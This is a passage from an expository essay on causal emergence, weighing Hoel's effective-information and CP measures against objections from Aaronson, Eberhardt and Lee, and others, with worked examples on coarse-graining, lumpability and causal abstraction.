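This holds however noisy the system is. For example, suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and each state leads at random to any member of its own group. Grouping raises effectiveness from 1/3 to 1 but reduces log₂ n from 3 to 1, so EI is 1 bit at both scales. Removing noise or convergence can increase EI only if some macrostates contain more microstates than others. Otherwise, EI at best stays the same.

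**The limit set by channel capacity.** For groups of any size, macro EI cannot exceed the channel capacity of the micro description.

1. Macro EI gives each of the k macrostates a probability of 1/k. In a macrostate with m members, each member therefore has a probability of 1/(km). This is a distribution over microstates, though usually not a uniform one.
2. Under that distribution I(U; V) is macro EI, so macro EI is no greater than I(X; Y) under the same distribution.
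3. Channel capacity is the highest value of I(X; Y) under any distribution, so macro EI cannot exceed it.

Step 2 also shows that any gain comes from changing the weights on the microstates. We can go from micro EI to macro EI by changing these weights and then ignoring the differences within each group, and ignoring differences can never add information. In the convergent eight-state system, the new weights add 0.46 bits and the grouping adds nothing.

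Hoel replied in the comments that causal emergence, like Shannon's theorem about codes, doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. He is right that macro EI can exceed micro EI without violating the inequality, because the two values come from different inputs. But the comparison with codes supports Aaronson at least as much as Hoel, since a better code only uses capacity that the channel already had.

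### Hoel's reply

Hoel gave his fullest answer on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that if the macro weights have to come from equal weights on the microstates, then the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb depends on how many arrangements of atoms make up each position of the switch. Suppose "up" covers 999 microstates for every one that "down" covers. Equal micro weights would put the switch up in 99.9% of trials, and a perfectly reliable switch would have about 0.01 bits instead of 1. In the comments, Hoel added the case of a neuroscientist who wants to know how much a drug weakens the influence of one neuron on another. The neuroscientist would first have to find out how many subatomic states count as "firing" and how many as "not firing".

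This is a convincing argument against using equal micro weights at both scales. A useful measure of how well a switch works should not require counting its atoms. But the experimenter can instead match the distributions by tossing a coin to choose "up" or "down" and then picking any microstate of the chosen position. The reliable switch then has 1 bit at both scales, however many atoms it contains. Hoel acknowledged in the comments that using the macro distribution at the micro scale would give 1 bit in Aaronson's example.

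He rejects this kind of matching as well, because it uses knowledge of one scale in experiments at the other. Giving macrostates more weight when they have more microstates uses micro knowledge in a macro experiment. Dividing the probability equally between groups of microstates, in his view, treats the micro scale as if it were a macro scale. The first complaint has some force, since a doctor who randomizes patients between two drugs knows nothing about their molecules and should not need to. The second is much weaker, because a person who can set the exact microstate of a switch can surely choose to set it to some version of "up" half the time without making the description of the switch any less detailed.

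Hoel's example of a system with four elements, A, B, C and D, has the same problem. A macro model leaves out D, and Hoel says that a matched comparison would have to leave D out of the micro model too, which would then no longer be a micro model. But if D stays at a fixed value during the macro experiment, the micro experimenter can hold it at that value and still record all four elements, so restricting the system's states doesn't require removing D from the micro model.

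Hoel also says that EI would lose its breakdown into determinism and degeneracy if the weights were not equal. But *Consilience in Causation*, his later paper with Comolatti, gives formulas that allow any distribution over the causes. For every such distribution, determinism minus degeneracy, multiplied by log₂ n, equals the mutual information. The breakdown therefore does not depend on equal weights, though they make the result easier to interpret.

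Hoel suggests that a system's surroundings may also supply the interventions by driving it with a regular pattern of inputs, and that some of these patterns may correspond to equal weights at a macro scale. The macro weights would then have a basis other than the experimenter's choice. Aaronson answers that unknown sources could also produce many other distributions. Even if a natural source weighted the macrostates equally, it would also act on the microstates, so the micro description would still be at least as informative under that source.

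Hoel argues that Aaronson must either give up comparing scales or accept that causal emergence is possible. Aaronson can avoid both options by using channel capacity, which lets us compare scales without first agreeing on how to weight the interventions. The micro description's capacity is always at least as high as the macro description's, and the two are often equal.

### Dividing states that behave alike

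Hoel's own comparison already has the dependence on atoms that he objects to. Micro EI weights every microstate equally, so it depends on how many microstates each switch position has. In the example with 999 microstates for "up", micro EI is about 0.01 bits if every version of a position has the same effect on the bulb. Macro EI is 1 bit, and the gain of 0.99 bits reflects only the number of atomic arrangements, not the wiring.

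We can also make a gain disappear without changing anything that matters. Suppose we divide state 8 of the eight-state system into seven versions that differ in some irrelevant detail, and all of them lead to the first version. Each macrostate then has seven members, and micro EI rises from 0.54 bits to 1, which eliminates the gain. A commenter under Aaronson's post proposed doing this physically by adding a cup of hot tea and a jug of cold milk to the system. They would mix to a different extent in each macrostate, so that every macrostate had the same number of microstates. This would remove the causal emergence, even though the tea and milk have no effect on the output.

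The same commenter considered a wire that turns a device on at high voltages and off at low ones. A description that divides the voltages into one high group and one low group has an EI of 1 bit. If we leave the wire unchanged but split the high group in two, the device is on in two thirds of the interventions, and EI falls to 0.92 bits. If we then split the low group in two as well, EI returns to 1 bit.

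Voltages in between, which turn the device on only some of the time, cause a further problem. To maximize EI, we would lump all of these together and divide the reliable ranges as finely as possible, which gives the unreliable voltages the least weight. But an engineer trying to find out why the device sometimes fails would look closely at the unreliable voltages.

These examples damage the theory more than the matched calculations alone, because they also weaken the defense that the gain depends on the weights but equal weights are the right ones. Equal weights are well defined only once we know what counts as a single state, and for most real systems the modeler decides how much detail to include. Physics might supply a privileged list of microstates, but nobody can carry out the calculation for a brain or a company at that level.

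Another commenter, Greg Ver Steeg, proposed dividing a description's channel capacity by the logarithm of its number of states, which removes the need to choose a distribution. The eight-state system still scores higher at the macro scale (1) than at the micro scale (1/3), but only because the macro description conveys the same 1 bit with fewer states, which no reductionist would deny. The measure also ignores how much control a description gives. The dial with 256 positions scores 1, and so does a description that distinguishes only its upper and lower halves, although the first conveys 8 bits and the second conveys 1.

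Hoel thinks critics should instead ask why anyone should use EI at all. In The Intrinsic Perspective, he admits that nobody has proved it to be the unique or best measure of causation, and that better measures might not show causal emergence. Aaronson raised a similar doubt, asking what useful thing we learn from finding that EI is higher at one scale than another.

### Choosing a distribution

Whether equal weights are a good choice depends partly on the alternatives. For example, a three-position switch might control a bulb that always lights when the switch is up, never lights when it is down, and lights half the time when it is in the middle. The table shows how much information the switch's position carries about the bulb under four distributions over the positions. The observed distribution is that of a hypothetical household that keeps the switch up 90% of the time and never uses the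 middle position.

| Distribution | Up | Middle | Down | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Observed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Capacity-achieving | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Local, around "up" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.31 |

The observed distribution is useful for predicting a system in normal operation but is a poor guide to what would happen if someone interfered. *Consilience in Causation* describes a ring of COPY gates, each of which copies the state of the one before. If all the gates are in the same state, they stay in it forever, and the observed distribution contains only that state. The mutual information is then 0, even though every gate controls the next. A system that has settled into a fixed state has the same problem. Many real systems also never settle into stable long-run frequencies to use as weights.

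A uniform distribution covers what would happen if someone intervened on a system, including in states the system rarely reaches on its own. Hoel's comparison with a clinical trial is a good reason to randomize, which, as *Consilience in Causation* notes, breaks any link between the intervention and other causes of the effect. The comparison doesn't justify equal probabilities, because a trial that gives the drug to two patients for every one on a placebo is still randomized.

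Equal weights can also give weight to absurd possibilities. Comolatti and Hoel retell a classic example in which you ask a friend to water your plant, the friend forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if your friend had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had. If both possibilities get equal weight, the Queen's failure to water the plant seems to have caused its death as much as your friend's. They consider a uniform distribution reasonable once a modeler has narrowed the model down to relevant events, as in a circuit of logic gates, so the result depends in good part on the modeler's judgment.

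A capacity-achieving distribution shows how much control a skilled operator could have over a system. Dividing a state into identical versions does not affect it, so it avoids the tea and milk problem. But it may give no weight to states that matter. For example, it leaves out the middle position of the switch, which is where someone trying to understand the flickering should look. It also cannot support causal emergence, since no coarse description has a higher capacity than the detailed one.

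A local distribution covers only the present state and others close to it. Comolatti and Hoel measure closeness by the number of binary digits that differ. Around the state 001, changing at most one digit gives 001, 101, 011 and 000, each with a probability of 1/4. Local distributions suit questions about what made a difference on a particular occasion, and they exclude remote possibilities such as the Queen watering the plant. But the modeler has to decide how close is close enough, and the result can depend on how the states are labeled. Comolatti and Hoel favor local distributions as a compromise but admit that the question of distance remains open.

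### Testing other measures of causation

If the gain came only from EI's equal weights, other measures of causation that use different distributions should not show it. Comolatti and Hoel tested this in 2022. Their main model has 16 microstates in two groups of eight. The system always moves to a state in the other group, so the macro description alternates between "on" and "off" with certainty. Within that pattern, they varied how random the micro transitions were and how many states converged on the same next state. They then subtracted the micro value of each measure from its macro value.

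They applied more than a dozen measures, several of which turned out to be identical, under uniform, observed and local distributions. Every measure showed gains in some cases, and gains appeared under all three distributions. The gains were generally larger when the micro transitions were noisy and convergent, and most prominent for the less likely transitions. For some of these, the micro value was negative, meaning the cause made its effect less likely, while the macro value was positive.

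Some gains are weaker evidence for the theory than others. The bit-flip measure, which records how much the next state changes when one digit of the present state flips, showed a gain under every condition in the main results. *Consilience in Causation*, the 2025 revision, nevertheless concludes that it is probably not a good measure of causation. The paper raises similar doubts about a measure based on the philosopher David Lewis's work, because that measure's average over all transitions was zero.

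Comolatti and Hoel concede one exception, which is that overall EI showed no gain under the observed distribution, as Aaronson's argument implies. They respond that individual transitions still showed gains, and that EI under the observed distribution is ordinary mutual information, which is not usually considered a causal measure. The ring of COPY gates supports the second point but doesn't answer the objection, because the data-processing inequality applies to every matched distribution, including ones an experimenter imposes.

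The exception must be wider than they say. The two groups in their main model are the same size, so by the first proof above, overall EI cannot show a gain under the uniform distribution either. A local distribution can produce a gain because it does not match the macro weights. In this model, the first digit of a state determines its group. If "local" means changing at most one digit, four of the five states in each local distribution belong to the same group, but the macro description gives each group a weight of 1/2. When the transitions are as noisy as possible, the average micro value is log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit at the macro scale.

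The paper also reports results for groups of 13 and 3 states, to check that its findings did not depend on the symmetry of the model. The symmetry had hindered a gain in EI. With the unequal groups and the noisiest transitions, uniform weights give 0.70 bits at the micro scale and 1 bit at the macro scale, and the difference comes entirely from the unequal sizes.

For several other measures, the gain remains when the distributions match. One example is the noisy eight-state system, in which each of states 1 to 7 leads at random to any of those seven. If half of the trials start in state 8 and the other half are divided equally among the first seven states, the macrostates A and B also have a probability of 1/2 each. The table gives the values of five of the measures for the transitions from state 3 to state 5 and from A to A under this distribution.

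| Measure | Formula | State 3 to state 5 | A to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | P(e \| c) − P(e \| C∖c) | 0.08 | 1 |
| Suppes | P(e \| c) − P(e \| C) | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Lewis | Eells's value ÷ P(e \| c) | 0.54 | 1 |
| Cheng | Eells's value ÷ necessity | 0.08 | 1 |
| Effect information | log₂ [P(e \| c) ÷ P(e \| C)] | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Effect information, which averages to EI when states are weighted equally, is the only one of the five measures that shows no gain. State 3 scores low on the other four because it rarely leads to state 5 and six other states are just as likely to lead there. Aaronson's objection therefore refutes the claim that a macro description contains more information under the same interventions, but it does not explain these gains.

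Eells's measure shows that these gains have a different explanation. State 3 scores 0.08 as a cause of state 5, but 0.54 as a cause of A, since it always leads to some member of A. Half of the apparent gain, from 0.08 to 0.54, comes from replacing a precise effect with a broader one. The other half, from 0.54 to 1, comes from replacing state 3 with A as the cause. If the system had not been in state 3, it might still have been in another member of A and produced the same effect, but it could not have produced that effect from outside A. This is a real difference in necessity, like the difference between a room's temperature and the exact arrangement of its molecules.

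## The view that causal power is spread over several scales

Some of the gains in the last section remained when the interventions at both scales matched, and those gains came from sufficiency and necessity. Hoel has rebuilt the theory around those two quantities and calls the new version causal emergence 2.0. He released it as a preprint in 2025, and the journal version is Hoel (2026), *Quantifying emergent complexity*. He names two faults in the first theory. It could detect causal emergence only by giving every state equal weight, and he now agrees that a theory of emergence should not rely on that assumption. It also picked only the scale with the highest EI, although engineers describe a computer as circuits, as machine code and as an operating system, and neuroscientists describe a brain as neurons, minicolumns and whole regions.

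The Intrinsic Perspective's *I figured out how to engineer emergence* attributes the second fault to habit. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi had been working on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that requires a system to have one dominant scale, and they unnecessarily built the same requirement into causal emergence. In the revised theory, the macro level no longer replaces the micro level. Hoel compares each description to a flat slice through a solid object and asks how much each description adds.

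### Scoring a description

The new score, CP (for "causal primitives"), runs from 0 to 1 and has two forms:

CP = sufficiency + necessity − 1

CP = determinism + specificity − 1

The first form is Eells's measure, averaged over all of a system's transitions. In the second, specificity is 1 minus degeneracy, so CP is the same as effectiveness in the old theory, and EI = CP × log₂ n. The revision therefore keeps effectiveness and drops the size term, log₂ n. One reason to adjust for size, given in the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, is that EI can never exceed log₂ n, so raw values for systems of different sizes are hard to compare.

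Because CP cannot exceed 1, the CP of a system's detailed description limits how much any coarser description can add. As in the first theory, causal emergence is impossible if the detailed description has no noise or convergence. Hoel accepts that this might be true of the whole universe, described in full as one closed system. But nobody could intervene on that system from outside, and he argues that all causation, including the emergent kind, would then disappear from the model.

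### Gains along a path

Hoel finds what each scale adds by following a path from the detailed description to a coarse one, merging states step by step. With four states, he might first merge states 1 and 2, then add state 3 to the pair. The gain at each step is the new CP minus the previous CP, and the degree of causal emergence is the total gain along the path.

Hoel admits only groupings that are dynamically consistent. To test this, he starts the system in every possible state, runs the detailed and coarse descriptions for five time steps, and rejects the grouping if their probabilities ever disagree. The path ends at the admissible grouping with the highest CP. If several tie, he takes the one with the most states, and then follows the longest admissible route to it.

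In Hoel's first example, four of eight states lead only to one another and have identical rows in the transition matrix. Each of the other four has its own next state. He reports that CP rises from 0.66 to 1 when the four interchangeable states become one. We can calculate CP for the steps in between from the second formula.

| Description | Number of states | CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing merged | 8 | 0.67 | – |
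| Two of the four merged | 7 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Three of the four merged | 6 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| All four merged | 5 | 1 | 0.13 |

Emergent complexity measures how evenly the gains are spread. If pᵢ is the share of the total gain that comes from step i, then

emergent complexity = Σ pᵢ log₂ (1/pᵢ)

It is 0 if one step provides the whole gain and log₂ L if all L steps provide the same amount.

Hoel compares two systems whose eight states end up merged into two groups of four. In one, the members of each group are interchangeable. Its CP rises from 0.14 to 0.41, with 0.18 of that coming from the last merger, so he calls the system "top-heavy". Its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the other system, one member of each group behaves differently from the rest, and the gains come earlier on the path. The preprint gives this system a complexity of 2.07 bits and the journal version 2.56, close to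 the maximum of 2.58 for six steps. Hoel takes the second system's higher complexity as a sign of structure at intermediate scales.

That interpretation is doubtful, because the system in the table also scores very high even though it has only one natural grouping. Its three gains have an emergent complexity of 1.57 bits out of a possible 1.58, which matches Hoel's example of intermediate structure as a proportion of the maximum. Merging two of the four interchangeable states is an arbitrary halfway stage, but the measure counts it as a scale with its own contribution.

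A shortcut in the preprint's supplement also suggests that the path exaggerates the difference between the two systems. Hoel adapts a method by Jiang Zhang and colleagues that looks for strong independent patterns in the transition matrix without searching through groupings. It finds one pattern in the top-heavy system, with a value of 0.61, and three in the other, with values of 0.49, 0.06 and 0.06, so a single pattern dominates there too.

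### All the groupings at once

A single path leaves out every grouping that is not on it. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) avoids this by scoring every possible grouping of a small system. It defines a grouping's contribution as the grouping's CP minus the highest CP of any finer description that can be turned into it by merging states. It keeps only the groupings with a positive contribution, which form the system's "emergent hierarchy".

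Most groupings fail this test. In a system of six states with a CP of 0.63, sorting the states into well-chosen pairs raises CP to 0.84, while another grouping of the same size lowers it to 0.13. In a system of five states, a source state feeds a cycle of two states, which feeds two final states. Only four of the 52 possible groupings contribute anything beyond the detailed description. The largest contribution comes from grouping the states into source, cycle and end, as an observer would probably do.

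Some hierarchies are bottom-heavy, with most contributions near the detailed description, some are top-heavy, with most near the coarsest, and others peak in between. To see how these shapes arise, Jansma and Hoel grew networks of 40 nodes and treated each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. New nodes were more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links. The hierarchies were bottom-heavy when this tendency was weak and top-heavy when it was strong. Contributions were most varied and most widely spread near the setting that produces "scale-free" networks, in which a few nodes have very many links. The result comes from five networks per setting and a search that samples only promising mergers, so it is suggestive evidence about larger systems.

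Jansma and Hoel can also build a system with a chosen profile. One such system has eight states in two separate cycles of four, like a machine that has two four-step programs and never switches between them. At every moment it repeats the current step with probability 0.2 or moves to the next with probability 0.8. CP is 0.76 for the eight states. Merging the steps of one program lowers it to 0.75, but merging each program's steps into its own single state raises it to 1. Of the 4,140 descriptions, this last one, which records only which program is running, is the only coarse one that contributes.

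Unlike Hoel's earlier work, this analysis includes groupings that fail the test of dynamical consistency. Jansma and Hoel say that applying the test made no significant difference, but they do not show the data. The test matters for any real application because, without it, a coarse description that makes wrong predictions could be credited with causal power.

### Does the earlier objection still apply?

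Hoel says the revision has "side-stepped" the debate about equal weights. His test case is the system from the last section with two blocks of four interchangeable states. Each state leads at random to any member of its own block. The blocks are the same size, so Aaronson's complaint about mismatched experiments does not apply.

Hoel then gradually raises each state's probability of leading to itself to 1. The values below follow from the formulas for EI and the second form of CP.

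| Probability that a state leads to itself | Micro EI (bits) | Macro EI (bits) | Micro CP | Macro CP | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.625 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

EI shows no causal emergence at any stage. In the first row, both descriptions convey 1 bit, which CP divides by log₂ 8 = 3 for the detailed description and log₂ 2 = 1 for the coarse one. The whole gain in CP therefore comes from dropping the size term. The same is true of Hoel's top-heavy system, where multiplying CP by log₂ n gives about 0.4 bits at both ends of the path.

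The version of CP that uses sufficiency and necessity has no size term to drop, and shows an even larger gain. Any one state leads to a given member of its block with probability 1/4. Without that state, the probability is 3/28, because only three of the other seven states can lead there. CP is 1/4 − 3/28 = 1/7 for the detailed description and 1 for the blocks. As in the noisy system of the last section, half of this gain comes from defining the effect more broadly and the other half from a real difference in necessity.

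The choice of weights matters again when the groups are unequal in size. Hoel still recommends equal weights at every scale, for the reason he gave Aaronson, that nobody should have to count the atoms in a light switch. Under that rule, CP in the convergent eight-state system rises from 0.18 to 1, a gain of 0.82. If state 8 instead receives half of the interventions at both scales, micro CP is 1/3 and the gain is 0.67. So 0.15 of the original gain came from changing the weights and the rest from the size term. Comolatti and Hoel's tests support the claim that gains can occur under many choices of weights, but the size of the gain depends on that choice, and so does any profile that compares the contributions of different scales.

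### Removing uncertainty or rewarding small models

Hoel defends CP by arguing that the coarse description removes real uncertainty, as an error-correcting code does. In the two-block system, the next block is certain even though the next state is not. The last row of the table supports him by showing that a description doesn't gain CP merely by being small. The coarse description in that row is as small as in the others, but it gains no CP over the detailed one, which has no uncertainty to remove.

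A reader asked Hoel whether such a gain is anything more than a better description. In his reply on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel called it "non-mysterious irreducibility" and compared it to an exclusive-or gate, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One input alone gives no information about the output, though how the gate works is easy to understand. The comparison is weak because both inputs together determine the output completely. The detailed description of the two-block system corresponds to both inputs, since it already includes every fact about the blocks.

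CP can also rise when a description discards reliable information. Suppose a system has eight switches, each of which should hold its position from one moment to the next, but seven slip one time in a hundred and the eighth slips one time in a thousand. The full description has 256 states, an EI of 7.42 bits and a CP of 0.93. Recording only the eighth switch lowers EI to 0.99 bits but raises CP to 0.99. In this example, CP is the average reliability of the switches, so ignoring any switch that is worse than average raises it. The machine with two programs has the same problem. Recording only which program is running raises CP from 0.76 to 1 but lowers EI from 2.28 bits to 1 bit, because it omits the next step, which is also fairly predictable.

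Hoel's partial answer is that the revised theory doesn't have to single out one scale, so the full description of the switches keeps its contribution of 0.93 and the eighth switch adds only 0.06. He also suggests bringing back the size term when a scientist wants a single scale that is both reliable and detailed. This is sensible practical advice, but in giving it he concedes that CP alone does not measure how much control a description offers, which is a large part of what people mean by causal power.

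Splitting states is a bigger problem for CP than for EI. Suppose that each position of a reliable switch has several versions, and that each version leads at random to any version of the same position. With one version of each position, CP is 1. With four it is 0.33, and with 512 it is 0.1, while EI stays at 1 bit. A modeler can therefore increase the degree of causal emergence by adding irrelevant detail at the lowest scale. CP is a reasonable measure of how much irrelevant detail a description contains, but a poor basis for comparing the causal emergence of real systems.

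### A person, a team and a firm

The revised theory is appealing as an account of agents because recognizing causal power at one scale no longer means dismissing it at others. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Now published*, Hoel applies the theory to the reader, whose microphysics, cells and psychological states may all contribute to what they do. Finding a large contribution from microcolumns would no longer imply that a person's reasons cause nothing. A person, a team and a firm could likewise all have causal power.

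A toy firm with one team and one employee shows how this might work. Each week, the firm is in one of two markets, the team is on one of two projects, and the employee is on one of two tasks. The firm always stays in its market, the team keeps its project nine weeks out of ten, and the employee's task is random each week. The table compares three descriptions of the firm.

| What the description records | EI (bits) | CP | Contribution |
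|---|---|---|---|
| Market, project and task | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Market and project | 1.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Market only | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |

All three scales contribute, so no single scale is the agent here. The profile also depends on facts about the firm. If the employee always kept the same task and the market were random, the two coarser descriptions would contribute nothing.

But the contributions also depend on the order in which we compare the descriptions. The theory starts with the most detailed description and credits it with all of its CP, then credits each coarser description only with the CP it adds. If we started from the top instead, the market would receive the full score of 1, and adding the project and then the task would only lower it. Nothing about the firm favors one direction over the other. Jansma and Hoel mention Shapley values as a possible future way to divide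 the credit. This method from game theory averages over the orders in which players could join.

Their contributions are not shares of a fixed total either. In the two-block system, there are 36 ways to merge one pair of states in each block, and each contributes 0.036. Together they contribute 1.29, more than the highest CP any description can have. So a profile does not show that a firm does 23% of the causing and its staff do the rest.

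Hoel proposes that free will requires a top-heavy profile, in which psychological states contribute the most, and he predicts that the brain is more top-heavy than the rest of the body. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that such a profile would probably be sufficient for free will if, in addition, nobody could predict the system except by letting it act and the system could consider alternatives to what actually happens. Jansma and Hoel argue that designers of brain implants should preserve the contribution of human psychology. Nobody has yet measured such a profile for a person, and the largest system in their paper has 40 states.

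The two extra conditions matter because a system can easily have a top-heavy profile without being anything like an agent. The machine with two programs has its only coarse contribution at the highest level that distinguishes anything, yet it has no goals and considers no alternatives. A firm whose market never changes would have a large contribution at the top even if nobody in it had ever decided to stay.

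## The view that a macro description is useful but adds no causal power

Hoel's revised theory rejects any grouping whose predictions disagree with those of the detailed description. His first theory had no such test and picked the permitted grouping with the highest effective information (EI). Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that this can lead to macro variables on which nobody could intervene in a well-defined way, and to macro models that give wrong answers over more than one time step. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst objects more generally that a macro description, though it can be more informative than a micro one, does not reveal any additional causal power.

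### Interventions with more than one outcome

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a badly chosen macro variable. Of its two main components, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* considers a finding that patients with a medium total are 20% less likely to develop heart disease. The finding has no causal interpretation, because a medium total could mean medium levels of both components or high LDL with low HDL. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines made this point in 2004.

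The invented risks below show the problem.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 20% |
| High | Low | Medium | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 10% |
| High | High | High | 20% |

If a patient has high LDL and high HDL, a doctor could bring total cholesterol down to medium by lowering LDL, which would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, or by lowering HDL, which would raise it to 30%. So setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect. Hoel's rule of averaging over the microstates gives a risk of 20%. The risk is then the same at every level of total cholesterol, as if cholesterol had no effect on the heart.

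Averaging is often harmless, as when a clinical trial averages over patients who respond differently to the same drug. Averaging over different versions of a cause is worse, according to a published peer review of Eberhardt and Lee's paper, because the effect then depends on how the experimenter carried out the intervention.

Another reviewer doubted that the cholesterol example counts against Hoel. If the two components cancel out, adding them together should reduce causal power, so a search for the highest EI would not select the total. This is true of the table, where EI falls from 0.02 bits for the two components to 0 for their total. But an ambiguous grouping can also have the highest EI. In a variant of the convergent eight-state system, for example, states 1 to 6 always lead to state 1, state 7 leads to state 1 or state 8 with equal probability, and state 8 always leads to itself.

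| Grouping | EI (bits) | Largest error in the probability of the next group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0 |
| 1–6, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1–3, 4–6, 7, 8 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1–7, 8 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| All eight together | 0 | 0 |

EI is highest when states 1 to 7 form macrostate A and state 8 forms macrostate B. Averaged over its seven members, A leads to B with probability 1/14. The true probability is 0 from states 1 to 6 and 1/2 from state 7, so the effect of setting the system to A depends on which member the experimenter uses. No grouping that avoids this ambiguity has an EI above 0.70 bits. The ambiguous grouping scores higher because it averages state 7, the only unreliable state, with six reliable ones. Only one trial in fourteen then starts in state 7, compared with one in three when state 7 is a group of its own.

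### Grouping before or after time passes

Eberhardt and Lee's other objection concerns the order of two operations. One is abstraction, or grouping states. The other is marginalization, which means leaving a variable out of a model while keeping its influence on the rest. Here, the omitted variable is the system's state at an intermediate moment, as when a scientist records a system every two minutes instead of every minute. The result should not depend on whether the scientist groups the states first or drops the intermediate moment first. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* expresses this as an equation, in which T is the transition matrix and A( ) is the operation of grouping its states:

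A(T) × A(T) = A(T × T)

The equation fails for the system above. If we run the detailed description for two steps and then group the states, the probability of going from A to B is 7%, because only trials that start in state 7 can end in B, and half of them do. If we group first, the macro model gives a 1/14 probability of moving from A to B at each step, which compounds to 14% over two steps and 52% over ten. The correct figure after ten steps is still 7%. The macro model implies that every trial eventually ends in B, but 13 out of 14 trials that start in A stay there forever.

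The macro model goes wrong because it assumes at every step that a system in A is equally likely to be in any of A's seven states, whereas the real system is never in state 7 after the first step. *Causal Emergence* traces both objections to Hoel's averaging and to his use of a maximum-entropy distribution, which here means equal weights, that is "extraneous to the system under investigation". If the experimenter always used state 1 to set the system to A, then A would never lead to B and EI would be 1 bit. The figure of 1/14 therefore reflects the choice of experiment as much as the system itself. Matching the experiments at the two scales would not remove this problem, because it comes from the weights within a group, whereas Aaronson's objection was about the weights given to different groups.

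Chen defends maximum entropy as the least biased way to intervene, because it fixes the macrostate and imposes no other pattern on the microstates. This defense works well for a gas. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that the microstates of a gas in equilibrium are evenly distributed whether someone has set its pressure or merely observed it. The gas's own motion mixes its molecules. The defense is much weaker for systems that don't mix like this, such as the eight-state system or a company whose employees keep the same jobs for years.

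Zhu and colleagues propose using the naturally occurring distribution of microstates. In their example, two identical shops each sell two products, and the owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose that the products cost $10 and $2 and that their sales vary independently and by equal amounts. If total sales rise in the usual way, which Zhu and colleagues call a natural macro intervention, each extra item brings in $6 on average. If an owner instead raises the total by advertising only the cheap product, each extra item brings in $2. The natural intervention has a well-defined effect that the owner can predict from past sales figures, but the prediction describes the shop only as long as customers keep their habits.

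### What a sound macro description must satisfy

Dynamical consistency rules out the kind of error that A and B produce. For a system with a transition matrix, the requirement, also known as lumpability, is that all members of a group have the same probability of leading to each group. If T(i, j) is the probability that state i leads to state j, then for any groups G and H,

Σ T(i, j) over all j in H is the same for every i in G

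The members of G may lead to different states within H, as the noisy states in Hoel's examples do. Liu and Zhang (2026) state the condition more generally in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*. Letting the system change state and then grouping the result must match grouping first and then applying the macro rules. They call the largest disagreement between the two the closure defect. For A and B, the defect is 0.43, the difference between state 7's true probability of leading to B and the 1/14 in the macro table.

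Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, gives a similar rule for causes and effects, that states should be merged only if they have the same causal effect. LDL and HDL could be added together if they affected the heart in the same way. With Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and others, he has used this approach to recover El Niño, a large-scale climate pattern, from detailed data on wind and sea temperature in the Pacific. So he accepts macro causes, but he thinks that merging all the states with identical effects, and no others, identifies a privileged level that keeps exactly the causal information in the micro description. Hoel's measure can be higher when states with different effects are merged too, as in the eight-state system.

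In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) base their account on the relation between software and hardware. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the exact state of each transistor. They call a macro level causally closed if setting its variables is enough to guarantee outcomes at that level, whatever the lower-level details.

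To test for causal closure, they sort a system's past macrostates into classes that give the same probabilities for the macro future, then sort its past microstates by the same criterion. The level is causally closed if the two sortings agree, because the micro history then contains no further distinction that matters for the macro future. They also define informational closure, which concerns prediction when nobody interferes, and computational closure, which concerns whether a level's computations are self-contained. We can control a causally closed level without managing its parts. As they note, raising the temperature of a glass of water is far easier than setting the momentum of one of its molecules.

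Barnett and Seth (2023), in *Dynamical independence*, look for macro processes that behave like dynamical systems with their own laws. They measure departure from this ideal by how much information the micro history adds about the macro process's next state once the macro history is known. A fully independent process scores 0. This condition can be weaker than dynamical consistency because it concerns how a system actually behaves. If the eight-state system starts in A, with all seven members equally likely, knowing the exact state adds 0.23 bits about whether B comes next. After the first step, the system is always in state 1 or state 8, and the exact state adds nothing. A and B then pass the test, even though the macro model would be wrong if an experimenter put the system back into state 7.

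*Abstraction between structural causal models* (Zennaro, 2022) describes causal abstraction as a map from a detailed causal model to a coarser one that commutes with interventions. Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the outcome into macro terms must give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the macro model.

How strict this requirement is depends on which interventions count. Zhu and colleagues compare a version from Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, which requires the same macro effect from every permitted way of carrying out a macro intervention, with a stricter one from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, which requires it from every possible way. Total cholesterol fails the stricter version, but it could pass the other if doctors were permitted to change it only by lowering LDL from a known starting point. Zhu and colleagues think that few aggregates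 used in economics or medicine would pass either version. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) therefore extends the theory to variables like total cholesterol by treating the lost detail as part of the model's unobserved influences. This makes such variables usable, but their effect still depends on how someone changes them.

### Validity and improvement

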